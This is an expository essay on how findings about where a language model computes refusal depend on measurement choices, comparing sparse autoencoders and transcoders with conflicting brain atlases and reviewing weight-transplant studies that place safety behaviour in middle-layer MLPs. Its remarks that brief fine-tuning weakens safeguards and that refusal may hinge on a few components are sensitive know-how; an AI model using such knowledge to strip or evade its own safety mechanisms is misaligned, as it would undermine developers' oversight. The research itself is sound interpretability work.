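# How much findings about where a language model computes a behaviour depend on where one looks

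## Layers, sites and dictionaries inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of repeated blocks called layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside these networks. Its researchers often make localization claims, which are statements that a model computes, represents or stores a behaviour in particular layers or in particular components, the smaller parts of a layer. Some researchers think such claims are broadly right and that many behaviours are located in a few places. Others think the computation is spread across most of the network. A third view is that a location only means something relative to the method used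 to find it, so two careful teams could name different layers for the same behaviour in the same model without either being wrong.

Language models learn to refuse requests, usually harmful ones, mostly late in training. Claims about where in the network they compute refusal look incompatible. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, argue that the weights behind refusal concentrate in the middle of the network. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, place only the decision in the middle and hold that the last few layers turn it into an actual refusal. In a Llama 3.1 model, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) places refusal in the early layers and the final one, with little in the middle.

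The claim that a model decides to refuse around its middle layer could mean at least four different things, and one can be true of a model without the others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a layer contains.

### The residual stream and its four sites

For every token in the text, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts out as the token's embedding e, which depends only on which token it is. Each layer then has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions: it consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each of which takes information from earlier tokens and brings it to the current one. The MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model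 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), with r(0) = e.

Here a(i) is the attention output of layer i, m(i) is the output of its MLP, and r(i) is the residual stream, the running sum after layer i. The equation doesn't show the order of the two additions. As *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) explains, attention goes first and produces an intermediate state r(i−1) + a(i), which the MLP takes as its input. Both parts also rescale their input beforehand, a step called normalization. So "the residual stream at layer 12" could mean the sum before layer 12, between its attention and its MLP, or after it.

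This way of looking at transformers goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. In their vocabulary a component "reads" from the stream when it takes a linear projection of it as input, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output. Whatever one component writes stays in the sum until a later one writes something that cancels it. Unrolling the equation makes the consequence plain:

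r(i) = e + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(i) + m(i).

If a researcher finds information about refusal in r(16), some component at or before layer 16 wrote it there. Layer 16 could have written it, or layer 9 could have written it and the next seven layers left it unchanged.

The MLP first expands its input into a wider vector, typically about four times as wide as the residual stream, and applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. The resulting numbers are the MLP activations, one per neuron. A final matrix, the down-projection, maps them back to the width of the stream to give m(i).

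That gives four sites, meaning exact places where someone reads or changes activations: the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP activations before the down-projection, and the MLP output. The attention output and the MLP output are also called write sites, because they hold what a component is about to add to the residual stream.

The sites also differ in whether their individual coordinates are meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour, so no single coordinate of the stream has special standing. In the MLP activations, the nonlinear function acts on one coordinate at a time, so a rotation would change the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Because of it, talking about individual neurons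 makes sense before the down-projection and much less sense after it.

### Dictionaries of features

Even where neurons make sense as units, many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, so it has to store them along directions that overlap. (Arora and colleagues question how far this disqualifies neurons as units for tracing a computation.) Researchers who accept the explanation look for the directions themselves, and the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, define it with two equations:

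z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The vector h holds the activations at one chosen site. The encoder (the matrix U, the offset b and a nonlinear function σ) turns h into a much longer vector z. From z, the decoder (the matrix D and the offset c) produces ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training pushes ĥ towards h, while a sparsity rule keeps nearly all entries of z at zero. The original form of this rule penalises the total size of z. TopK keeps only the k largest entries on each input, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry and zeroes any value below it.

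Each column of D is one feature, a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z is a coefficient that gives the feature's strength on the current input. Together, the directions form a dictionary. The researcher chooses its width, the number of features, before training. Shi and colleagues relay a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, that a dictionary with 30 million entries wouldn't show that the model has 30 million features. The collection holds more than 400 sparse autoencoders, covering every layer of the two smaller models at three sites per layer. Each autoencoder describes the activations at only one site in one layer.

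A transcoder keeps the encoder, the decoder and the sparsity rule but changes the target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train it to take in the input of an MLP and predict the output of that MLP, so that it can stand in for the MLP itself. A sparse autoencoder's feature describes a state of the network; a transcoder's feature describes a step. It has a direction in the input that switches it on (a row of U) and another direction that it contributes to the output (a column of D). This makes connections between layers easy to calculate. When feature j in a later layer is active, the direct contribution of an earlier feature k to it is

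zₖ × ⟨Dₖ, uⱼ⟩,

the current strength of feature k times the overlap between what k writes and what j reads. The overlap comes straight from the weights and is the same on every input. The calculation covers only the direct path through the residual stream, though, and it describes the transcoders. How well it describes the model depends on how closely they imitate the MLPs.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, stretch the idea over depth with the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. The prediction for the MLP output at layer i is a sum over everything that features at layers 1 to i send there:

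m̂(i) = D(1→i) z(1) + D(2→i) z(2) + … + D(i→i) z(i).

In a cross-layer transcoder, "a feature in layer 5" means a feature whose encoder reads at layer 5, even if most of what it writes arrives at layer 20. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose MLPs are replaced by such a transcoder may use different mechanisms from the original. A LessWrong post, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argues that training favours early features that do the work of later ones, so the dictionary can place a step in an earlier layer than the one where the model performs it. The post attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. Writing equally strongly to four layers therefore incurs at most twice the penalty of writing to one.

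*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduces the most general design, the crosscoder. Its encoder sums contributions from several layers into one coefficient per feature, and it has a separate decoder for each layer it reconstructs. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are special cases. Lindsey and colleagues motivate the design with a hypothetical model in which two features are present from some layer L onwards, the MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into a third, and all three remain at layer L+4. Separate dictionaries for the five layers would list 13 features (five copies of each original feature and three of the new one), whereas a good crosscoder would list three.

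A crosscoder indicates where a feature is located by the length of the feature's decoder vector at each layer. These lengths are hard to interpret. If they rise gradually over ten layers, the layers may be building the feature jointly, or a single layer may have produced it and later ones amplified it. Lindsey and colleagues say that the lengths alone aren't enough to tell which happened. *fmxcoders* also warns that decoder lengths can spread evenly over many layers when only one or two of them drive the feature.

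### Four meanings of "computed here"

The claim that the model decides to refuse around its middle layer could mean, at its weakest, that information about the coming refusal is readable there. Researchers check this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations at a site and predicts some property of the input or output. *EmoRSS* (2026), a method for reducing needless refusals, is a typical example. It fits one logistic regression per layer to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, to separate requests that the model will refuse from requests that it will answer. Each layer's score is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request gets a higher value than a randomly chosen answered one. The method calls the layer with the best score the "refusal-sensitive layer".

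A probe's good score doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but nobody would say that the model had been planning.

A stronger reading is causal, meaning that changing this place changes the behaviour. Researchers test this in several ways. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, such as a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one, copy the activations at one site from one run into the other, and check whether the output shifts towards that of the run they copied from. Ablation removes the contribution of a component or feature by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs (mean ablation). Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model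 runs. Testing thousands of components one at a time is slow, so many studies instead use attribution, which estimates the effects by multiplying the difference in a component's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

Components that matter can then be assembled into a circuit, a small set of parts that accounts for the behaviour. Arora and colleagues test a circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it and computing

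faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m now stands for some measure of the behaviour, such as the model's preference for one answer over another, and C, M and ∅ are the model with only the circuit intact, the whole model, and the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour.

A successful intervention doesn't show that the behaviour originates at the site of the intervention, because that site may only carry information computed elsewhere. In the residual-stream equation, adding a direction to r(i) is the same operation as adding it to m(i), because the resulting sum is identical. Successful steering after layer 16 therefore doesn't show whether the MLP of layer 16 normally writes that direction. Ablation does distinguish the two sites, because removing a direction from m(i) removes only what that MLP wrote along it, while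 removing it from r(i) also removes what earlier components wrote along it.

A behaviour can also be located in a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, rather than in its activations, which change with each input. On this reading, the middle layers are special because they carry what safety training added. Zong and colleagues test this by copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without safety training, then counting how many harmful requests the resulting model refuses. They copy all the attention weights, all the MLP weights, a run of neighbouring layers, or the MLPs of four layers at a time. Because the two models have the same architecture, any change in behaviour must come from the copied weights.

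The team says this shows where the information is stored, but not how the model computes with it. Another limitation is that a transplant can only detect differences between the two models. If both models recognize harmful requests in layer 6, and safety training only linked that recognition to a refusal in layer 10, the transplant will identify layer 10 and miss layer 6.

Finally, "computed here" may mean that a feature with a suitable name fires here. Hanna and Ameisen describe the usual way of naming a feature, which is to look at the inputs on which it is most active and the tokens whose probability it directly raises or lowers, then write a label that fits both. They then test the feature's causal effect by setting it to zero or multiplying it. Without that test, finding a refusal feature in a layer-16 dictionary doesn't show that the model forms the concept at layer 16. The dictionary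 contains only layer-16 features, and these will include any direction that an earlier layer wrote and no layer in between cancelled.

Shi and colleagues have a finer scale for claims about features, with six levels. At the first, the feature is statistically present in the activations. The second requires recovering the feature's value accurately, and the third requires recovering its direction. At the fourth, a reconstruction can be swapped in without changing the model's behaviour. At the fifth, interventions change the behaviour through the claimed pathway, and at the sixth, the account predicts the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to. Shi and colleagues note that meeting one level doesn't imply meeting the ones below. For instance, one can read off a feature's value accurately without having found its true direction, and a replacement can preserve a model's behaviour by computing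 it in another way.

### What can vary while the model stays fixed

None of the choices above changes the model. Even with the weights fixed and one of the four meanings chosen, a researcher still has many decisions to make, starting with which layer and site to measure. A model with 32 layers and four sites in each has 128 places to measure, and the results may peak in different layers at different sites.

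Each of those 128 places exists once for every token. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two separate nodes of a circuit. For refusal, the position plausibly matters a good deal, since the end of the harmful phrase, the end of the prompt and the first words of the answer are different moments. *EmoRSS* uses the end of the prompt. Kompella and Mahajan take one direction from the prompt, by comparing harmful with harmless requests, and another from the point where the model gives its verdict, by comparing refusals with compliant answers. They also distinguish between adding a direction during a single pass through the network and adding it at every token the model generates.

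Using a dictionary adds three more choices: its family, its width and its random seed. A family is a set of dictionaries that one group trains by one recipe and releases together, such as Gemma Scope or, for Llama models, Llama Scope. Families differ in training data and sparsity rule, and dictionaries within a family can differ in width. Two training runs with the same recipe, data and width but different seeds start from different random numbers and may not learn the same features.

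Experiments that intervene on a model must choose a strength as well as a layer. Dimakopoulos and colleagues steer with a feature's decoder vector, scaled to the average length of the activations at that layer. They screen all candidates at one strength, then tune the strength separately for the best forty. They steer only at the middle layer, which they chose in advance because earlier work had placed factual knowledge there. Successful steering in this design is therefore no evidence that the middle layer works better than any other. Kompella and Mahajan compare layers, but at a single strength that had worked well at layer 10 of their model. An intervention of fixed size is smaller relative to the residual stream at layers where the stream's vectors are longer, so part of any difference between layers in such a comparison could come from the strength.

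## What conflicting brain atlases taught neuroscience about location

Neuroscientists have argued since the nineteenth century about where in the brain a given function happens, and their answers depend on similar measurement choices. Most studies of the human brain start from an atlas, a map that divides the brain, or only the cortex (its folded outer sheet), into labelled regions. Nobody can record every neuron in a living person, so researchers report the average signal in each region, and these averages change if the borders move.

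### Why atlases disagree

Atlas makers need a rule for drawing borders. In one of the earliest atlases, published in 1909, Korbinian Brodmann drew them where he saw the type and density of cells change under the microscope. Later atlases follow the folds of the cortex, the bundles of nerve fibres that run between regions, patterns of activity, or some mixture of these. Researchers usually measure activity with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural firing. Neuroscientists call two places functionally connected when their signals rise and fall together, and they call a set of such places a functional network.

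These rules give different borders, and Constable (2026) reviews the mismatches in *Structure–function relationships across scales*. The borders that anatomists see between the cortex's thin sheets of cells rarely coincide with changes in the density of receptors, the molecules through which neurons receive chemical signals. Outside the primary sensory and motor areas, it is often unclear where a border should go. No species has a consensus atlas. Even the macaque monkey, for which anatomists have extensive data on cells and connections, has at least six atlases in common use.

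Atlas makers also choose how finely to divide the brain. Most human atlases have between 100 and 400 regions, and a few have as many as 5,000. Constable warns against treating any of these regions as a unit, because each may hold tens of millions of neurons that don't all do the same thing.

Another problem with borders that follow activity is that they move. When researchers compute a separate atlas for each of several tasks, the atlases differ, and the differences are regular enough that one can predict the task from the atlas. Critics suspect that the algorithm is responsible, because a small change in one region might alter the whole map. Constable replies that connection patterns also change inside the regions of a fixed atlas, where no border can move, and that those changes predict the task as well. This shows that something in the brain does reorganize, but it leaves open how much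 of the border movement is real.

Most atlases also describe an average person, which can mislead researchers who compare individuals. *Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity* illustrates this with two twins and an unrelated person watching a film. The unrelated person has the same responses as the twins, but in other cortical locations. Researchers who assume that everyone's regions line up would find that only the twins match in a given region, and would mistake a difference in location for a difference in processing.

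*The effect of using group-averaged or individualized brain parcellations* measured how the choice of atlas affects research on psychosis. Patients had weaker functional connectivity than healthy people under both kinds of atlas, but the difference was larger with the group atlas. The set of affected connections was 7.7% smaller with individual atlases. Some of the difference found with the group atlas had come from misplaced borders.

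### One name for several places

In The Transmitter's *Name this network*, Lucina Uddin, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, counts more than 20 widely used functional brain atlases. She also quotes three papers about a network that includes the anterior insula, a patch of cortex in a deep fold at the side of the brain. The papers describe different functions for the network and use different names for it: the cingulo-opercular network, the salience network and the ventral attention network.

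The opposite confusion, where one name refers to different regions, may be worse. Kong, Spreng and colleagues (2025), in *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results*, compare the "salience" networks of four atlases and find that they cover mostly different parts of the brain. Two laboratories could therefore both report that a task engages the salience network even though the regions they identified barely overlap.

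In 2020 the Organization for Human Brain Mapping endorsed a committee to standardize the names of brain networks, the Workgroup for HArmonized Taxonomy of NETworks (WHATNET). Its report, *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature* (Uddin, Betzel and colleagues, 2023), includes a survey in which researchers looked at 100 brain images, seven of them decoys, and typed a name for each network. On the clearest images, 97% recognized the somatomotor network (touch and movement), 93% the default network (regions that are less active during most tasks than at rest) and 92% the visual network. On one of the hardest, the most popular answer was "salience network", from 22% of respondents. Of the 611 people who answered anything, only 77 finished. Hard images drew fewer answers, probably because people skipped what they couldn't name, so real agreement on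 them may be even lower.

The committee couldn't agree on a universal naming scheme. Its report cites open scientific questions, such as how networks vary between people and over time. Uddin's essay says more bluntly that many scientists were too invested in their own names. So WHATNET settled for rules on reporting. It asks researchers to compare a new finding with one or more published atlases, name those atlases, and say how their participants differ from the people whose data were used to build them. It also asks them to avoid naming a pattern after a single function ("pain network") and to consider adding an anatomical label. A difference in activation between two tasks isn't automatically a network. For connectivity analyses, the committee refers researchers to the society's existing guidelines. By 2025 the advice had become stricter. Kong and colleagues report that the committee now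 recommends using several atlases from different laboratories.

Their Network Correspondence Toolbox makes this practical. A researcher uploads a brain map, and the software projects the map and the atlases onto the same model of the cortex. For each network in each atlas, it computes the Dice coefficient,

Dice(A, B) = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

which is twice the area that the map and the network share, divided by the sum of their areas. The value runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Large areas overlap by luck, so the software also runs a spin test. It rotates one of the maps to 1,000 random positions on a spherical model of the cortex and checks how often chance does as well as the real placement. The first analysis covered 16 atlases with between 7 and 25 networks each, and a later release has 23 atlases.

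A map of brain activity during a working-memory task matches networks called "frontoparietal" in more than one atlas. But the map for a task about reading other people's intentions overlaps significantly with "ventral attention" in one atlas and with "language" and "context" in another. Kong and colleagues advise great caution about giving that map any network name. Thomas Yeo, one of the toolbox's makers, is more optimistic, saying in *New 'decoder' tool translates functional neuroimaging terms across labs* (Barker, 2024) that poor matches might point to something new about the brain. The toolbox replaces a label such as "in the salience network" with a list of overlaps under stated definitions, but it doesn't establish which atlas is right.

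### When a new atlas gives a new answer

Inconsistent names would be only a nuisance if findings stayed the same from one atlas to another. Revell, Silva and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *A Framework for Brain Atlases*, using the hypothesis that epileptic seizures spread along the brain's fibre tracts. If the hypothesis is right, the pattern of correlated activity should become more like the physical wiring during a seizure.

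The team traced fibres with diffusion MRI, which follows the movement of water along them, and recorded activity through electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. They then measured the relationship between how strongly two regions were physically connected and how strongly their activity was correlated, before and during a seizure. They did this with 55 different atlases, using the same recordings each time.

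Averaged over ten patients, the correlation rose significantly during seizures with an atlas called AAL2, even after the team corrected for running 55 tests. In one patient whose data they show in detail, it rose with AAL2 and two other standard atlases but not with the Hammersmith atlas, although Hammersmith and AAL2 have regions of similar size. A researcher using only the Hammersmith atlas could have concluded from that patient that seizures are unrelated to the wiring. Ten patients are too few to show how often this happens. The rise also appeared with some atlases whose regions the team had generated at random, so an atlas doesn't need anatomically correct borders to detect it.

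In *Can hubs of the human connectome be identified consistently with diffusion MRI?*, Gajwani, Oldham and colleagues (2023) looked for the brain's hubs, the regions with unusually many or strong connections. They used scans of 294 healthy young adults to build the average wiring map in 1,760 ways, combining four atlases with ten fibre-tracing procedures and 44 methods of pooling data across people. The hubs' locations varied across these maps. With a 200-region atlas, tracing methods that follow one best path put the strongest hubs near the supplementary motor area, towards the top of the brain, while methods that sample many possible paths put them in the primary visual areas at the back. Hub maps from these two families of methods had an average rank correlation of 0.30, compared with about 0.65 for maps within one family.

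The atlas also distorted the results. In 69% of the 1,760 versions, the correlation between a region's connectivity and its surface area was above 0.70, so a region can apparently look like a hub largely because the atlas draws it big.

The importance of the atlas relative to other choices will vary, but *The homotopic connectivity of the functional brain* directly compares two choices for connections between matching regions of the two hemispheres. Changing the threshold for counting a region as active gave a map that correlated with the original at 0.77 or 0.78, while changing the atlas gave correlations between 0.35 and 0.37.

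Some findings hold up when the atlas changes. *General anaesthesia decreases the uniqueness of brain functional connectivity* uses an atlas derived from the activity of awake people, which might not suit unconscious ones. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with an atlas based on anatomical landmarks and got the same result, which the original analysis alone could not have guaranteed.

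### The dispute over localization

People who make brain atlases assume that the brain has regions worth assigning functions to, and neuroscientists have disputed that assumption too. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had understood speech but for years had said little except a single syllable, and found damage in the left frontal lobe. More patients with similar damage followed, and "Broca's area" became the standard example of a located function.

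Sceptics can reply that natural lesions make poor experiments. As Constable notes, their edges are hard to define and they may cross several functional regions. The brain may also have reorganized around the damage, and doctors seldom have measurements from before it. The localizers' best answer is that surgeons can avoid some of these problems by briefly disrupting one spot with an electrode in an awake patient, but surgeons can test only the few places that the operation exposes.

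The American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to do better by making the lesions himself. In the 1920s he trained rats to run mazes, removed different amounts of cortex from different places, and tested them again. Their performance depended mainly on how much cortex they had lost and hardly on where, a result Lashley called mass action. It was the best evidence yet that at least some abilities depend on the cortex as a whole. But a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own movements. If each sense has its own region, a small lesion anywhere leaves the rat with other cues, while a large one takes away several at once. Lashley's result could therefore reflect the choice of mazes as the test rather than how the cortex is organised.

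In the 1990s Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used fMRI to identify an area on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects, and proposed that it specializes in perceiving faces. Haxby and colleagues (2001) showed people pictures of faces, houses, cats, chairs and other objects, and measured the pattern of activity across the whole surrounding cortex. They split each person's data in half and checked whether the pattern for, say, chairs in one half was more like the chair pattern in the other half than like the pattern for another category. It nearly always was. The method worked almost as well when they excluded the locations that responded most strongly to the categories they were comparing. They found information about faces outside the face area, and some information about other objects within it.

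Localizers reasonably replied that the brain may never use the information a scientist can read from a region, just as a successful probe doesn't show that a language model uses the information the probe finds. Causal evidence also supports them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work with lesions, drugs and electrical stimulation showing that face-selective neurons take part in perceiving faces. This work doesn't show what those neurons compute, or that they compute it without the surrounding cortex. The distributed view has meanwhile become the basis of a method called *hyperalignment*, which models each person's cortex as a mixture of overlapping patterns rather than as neighbouring areas with borders.

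Recent recordings from mice give both camps new evidence. A team at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden mapped the mouse prefrontal cortex by the firing of single neurons. The map matched the connections between areas better than it matched the traditional borders between cell types, so even people who firmly believe in regions may need to redraw the borders.

The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that all ran the same visual decision task, recorded from 279 brain areas in 139 mice for its 2025 brain-wide map. Signals about the image on the screen appeared first in the classical visual areas, while signals about the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. Researchers who think a single area computes the movement signal can answer that it may spread to many others afterwards, and recordings alone don't show which areas produce a signal and which only receive it. Those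 who think the computation is distributed can fairly ask for evidence that the receiving areas don't use the signal.

Part of this disagreement may be about scale. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues tested whether neurons in 43 cortical regions fall into distinct functional groups. They used more than 14,000 units (the signals of individual neurons, as far as the electrodes can separate them) from the same recordings. Across the whole cortex, neurons do form distinct groups, roughly by region, but within a single region such groups are rare outside the primary sensory areas. Researchers comparing regions would therefore find more specialization than researchers looking within one.

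### Why damage and silencing mislead

Animal experiments solve most of the problems with Broca's evidence, because the researcher chooses the site and can record beforehand. Their results can still be misleading, and Hu and colleagues discuss two examples.

A male zebra finch learns one song and repeats it for life. Otchy and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced a small region that feeds into the bird's song circuit, and the song degraded at once. When they permanently destroyed the same region, the song also degraded but recovered within days. If singing required the region, destroying it should have harmed the song more than silencing it temporarily.

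Sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits that normally receive steady input from the region, so part of the damage to the song did not come from losing anything the region computes. After a lesion, those circuits have time to adjust and can then produce the song without the region. An experimenter with only the silencing result would overestimate the region's importance. Lesions can cause the opposite error. If another region had learned to do the job in the meantime, the bird would also sing again, and a region that normally matters would look dispensable. The song's recovery fits both explanations, but recordings from the downstream circuits could distinguish them. Otchy and colleagues found that activity there recovered over the same days as the song.

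Li and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to wait briefly before making a movement they had already planned. During the wait, neurons at the front of the motor cortex in both hemispheres fire in a way that predicts the movement. Briefly silencing one hemisphere disrupted its activity, but the activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the silencing. When the team silenced both hemispheres, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait.

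Each hemisphere, then, can hold the plan and restore it in the other. A researcher who ran only one-sided experiments would probably conclude that neither side is needed on its own, which is true as far as it goes. Only the double experiment shows that the plan depends on the pair.

### The same information in different layouts

Atlas makers usually assume that if two people's brain maps differ, their brains compute something different. Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2025), in *Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies*, tested this with fMRI data from 207 pairs of unrelated people doing tasks such as gambling, moving parts of their bodies and looking at emotional faces. They divided each brain into 518 regions and compared the two people in each pair, region by region, in two ways.

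Let xᵢ and yᵢ be two people's patterns of activity across the same brain region in condition i. To compare layouts, the team computed the cosine similarity of xᵢ and yᵢ, which is high if the same spots are active in both people. To compare representations, they measured the distance between every two conditions within each person, which gave 253 distances per person and region for the 23 conditions. They then compared one person's distances, d(xᵢ, xⱼ), with the other's, d(yᵢ, yⱼ).

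Suppose the second person had exactly the first person's activity, with the spots in scrambled order. The layouts would hardly match, yet every distance would be identical, and anything that one could work out from the first person's distances would follow from the second's. (Rotating the residual stream of a language model has a similar effect.)

*Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (Petre, Lindquist and Wager, 2026) found that similar representations were more common across people than similar layouts. The difference was greatest in regions far from the senses, which combine many kinds of information, and it appeared again in an hour of scans of each person at rest. The exception was regions under strong architectural constraints, such as sensory and motor cortex with a lot of myelin (the insulation around nerve fibres), where people with different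 layouts tended to have different representations. How much location matters for understanding a brain therefore depends on the region being studied.

The team also compared relatives to learn where layouts and representations come from, but the answers look much less settled than the main result. The 2025 paper calls layout "highly heritable", although its estimate was only 0.04 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.06). The estimate for representations was 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.05), so the two intervals overlap. The 2026 preprint, which studied 394 twins, again finds representations less heritable than layouts. It also finds that representations are sensitive to the environment in which people develop, whereas the earlier paper had found no role for a shared early environment.

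Petre and colleagues see a parallel in artificial networks. Two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights tend to learn similar representations, even though their individual weights differ. Kapoor (2025) finds that a layer in one network best matches the layer at the corresponding depth in the other, on both strict and lenient measures of similarity, and even across different architectures. A claim about a layer is therefore more likely to hold for a retrained model than a claim about neuron 500 in that layer.

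### What carries over to language models

Many of the neuroscientists' problems don't arise in a language model. The boundaries between layers are clear because engineers defined them. Researchers can record every activation at every site, then run the same input again with only one thing changed. Broca had no earlier measurements of his patient, and a finch is never in exactly the same state after an experiment. A model's weights also don't adjust in the days after someone ablates a component, although later components can partly compensate within the same run.

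Even complete records don't settle what to count as a unit, though. An atlas divides up tissue and a learned dictionary divides up directions in activation space, but in both cases a person chose the rule and the number of pieces. Hu and colleagues point out that the features of a sparse autoencoder are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. A dictionary has to reconstruct the activations it describes, which is a stricter requirement than most atlases face, but two dictionaries can both do this well and still divide the activations differently. A report of "a refusal feature in layer 16" should therefore name the dictionary used, just as a report of "the salience network" should name the atlas.

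Checking such a claim against another dictionary should be far easier than checking a claim about the brain against another atlas. Two dictionaries for the same site describe the same vectors, so a researcher can compare their features directly, without any equivalent of warping one person's cortex onto another's.

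## The case that safety behaviour sits in a few layers or components

Localists think safety training leaves most of the network nearly unchanged and puts safety behaviour into a small part, perhaps a few layers or under 1% of the neurons.

A little further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Zong and colleagues argue that this makes sense if a small subset of weights carries most of the refusal behaviour, because any update that changes those weights will change refusal a lot. This brittleness alone is weak evidence for the view, though, because refusal would also be brittle if training spread it so thinly over all the layers that almost any update disturbed it. The view also has practical appeal, since a developer who knew which components mattered could monitor them or protect them during later training.

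### Safety directions, layers, heads and neurons

This view took shape in 2024, when Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations strongly influenced refusal in each model they studied, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. The residual stream can carry a direction through many layers, so the result didn't tie refusal to a particular place, but it suggested that refusal had a compact mechanism that researchers could find. Wollschläger and colleagues later argued that several such directions exist.

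Other groups have attributed safety behaviour to specific parts of a model. Wei Zhao's group in Singapore described "safety layers", and Chen and colleagues described "safety neurons". Boyi Wei and colleagues found safety-critical regions that made up about 3% of a model's weights. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) described "safety heads", attention heads with an unusually large effect on whether a model behaves safely, and found that models fine-tuned from the same base model share some of them.

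These groups mostly agreed that the important part was small but disagreed about where it was. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, point out that Chen and colleagues find safety neurons in the MLPs, while Yiran Zhao and colleagues (2025) find them in attention. Liang and colleagues also find that the neurons depend on the language of the request. The sets for English and other widely used languages overlap a fair amount, but the sets for languages with little training data overlap much less, both with English and with one another.

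### Moving weights from a safe model to an unsafe one

Zong and colleagues ran their transplants on two pairs of models. In the Qwen pair, the safe model is RealSafe-R1-7B, which had safety training on about 15,000 examples, and the unsafe one is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both have 28 layers. The Llama pair is two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with 32 layers. From each of three sets of harmful requests, they kept up to 30 that the safe model refused and the unsafe model answered. After each transplant, they counted the refusals by reading every answer themselves.

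| Model pair | Requests (30 each) | All attention weights | All MLP weights | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen | AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 10 | 18 |
| Llama | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 | 18 | 0 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 0 | 17 | 10 | 0 |

In every row, the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. The difference was even clearer when the team repeated the experiment on the Qwen pair with 100 requests, where the MLP weights restored 61 refusals and the attention weights 8. Part of the difference may come from the number of weights transplanted, because the MLPs hold about four times as many weights as the attention parts in Llama 3.1 8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen model. The Llama result on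 SGXSTest also counts against attributing refusal to the MLPs alone. The safe model refused all 30 requests, but the MLP weights restored only four refusals and the attention weights none. Most of the refusals must need both kinds of weights together, unless they depend on the few weights that belong to neither.

Transplanting the MLP weights also restored wrongful refusals. Of 100 harmless requests that the safe Qwen model wrongly refuses, the unsafe model refused 33 after the MLP transplant and 2 after the attention transplant. So at least part of what the MLP weights transfer is a general tendency to refuse.

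To find the depth, the team divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search. The search copied each block by itself and kept the one that restored the most refusals, then kept adding whichever remaining block helped most until it had copied them all. The six searches, one for each combination of two pairs and three sets of requests, all chose layers 8 to 11 first. The team calls this region the middle of the network, although it is closer to a third of the way through.

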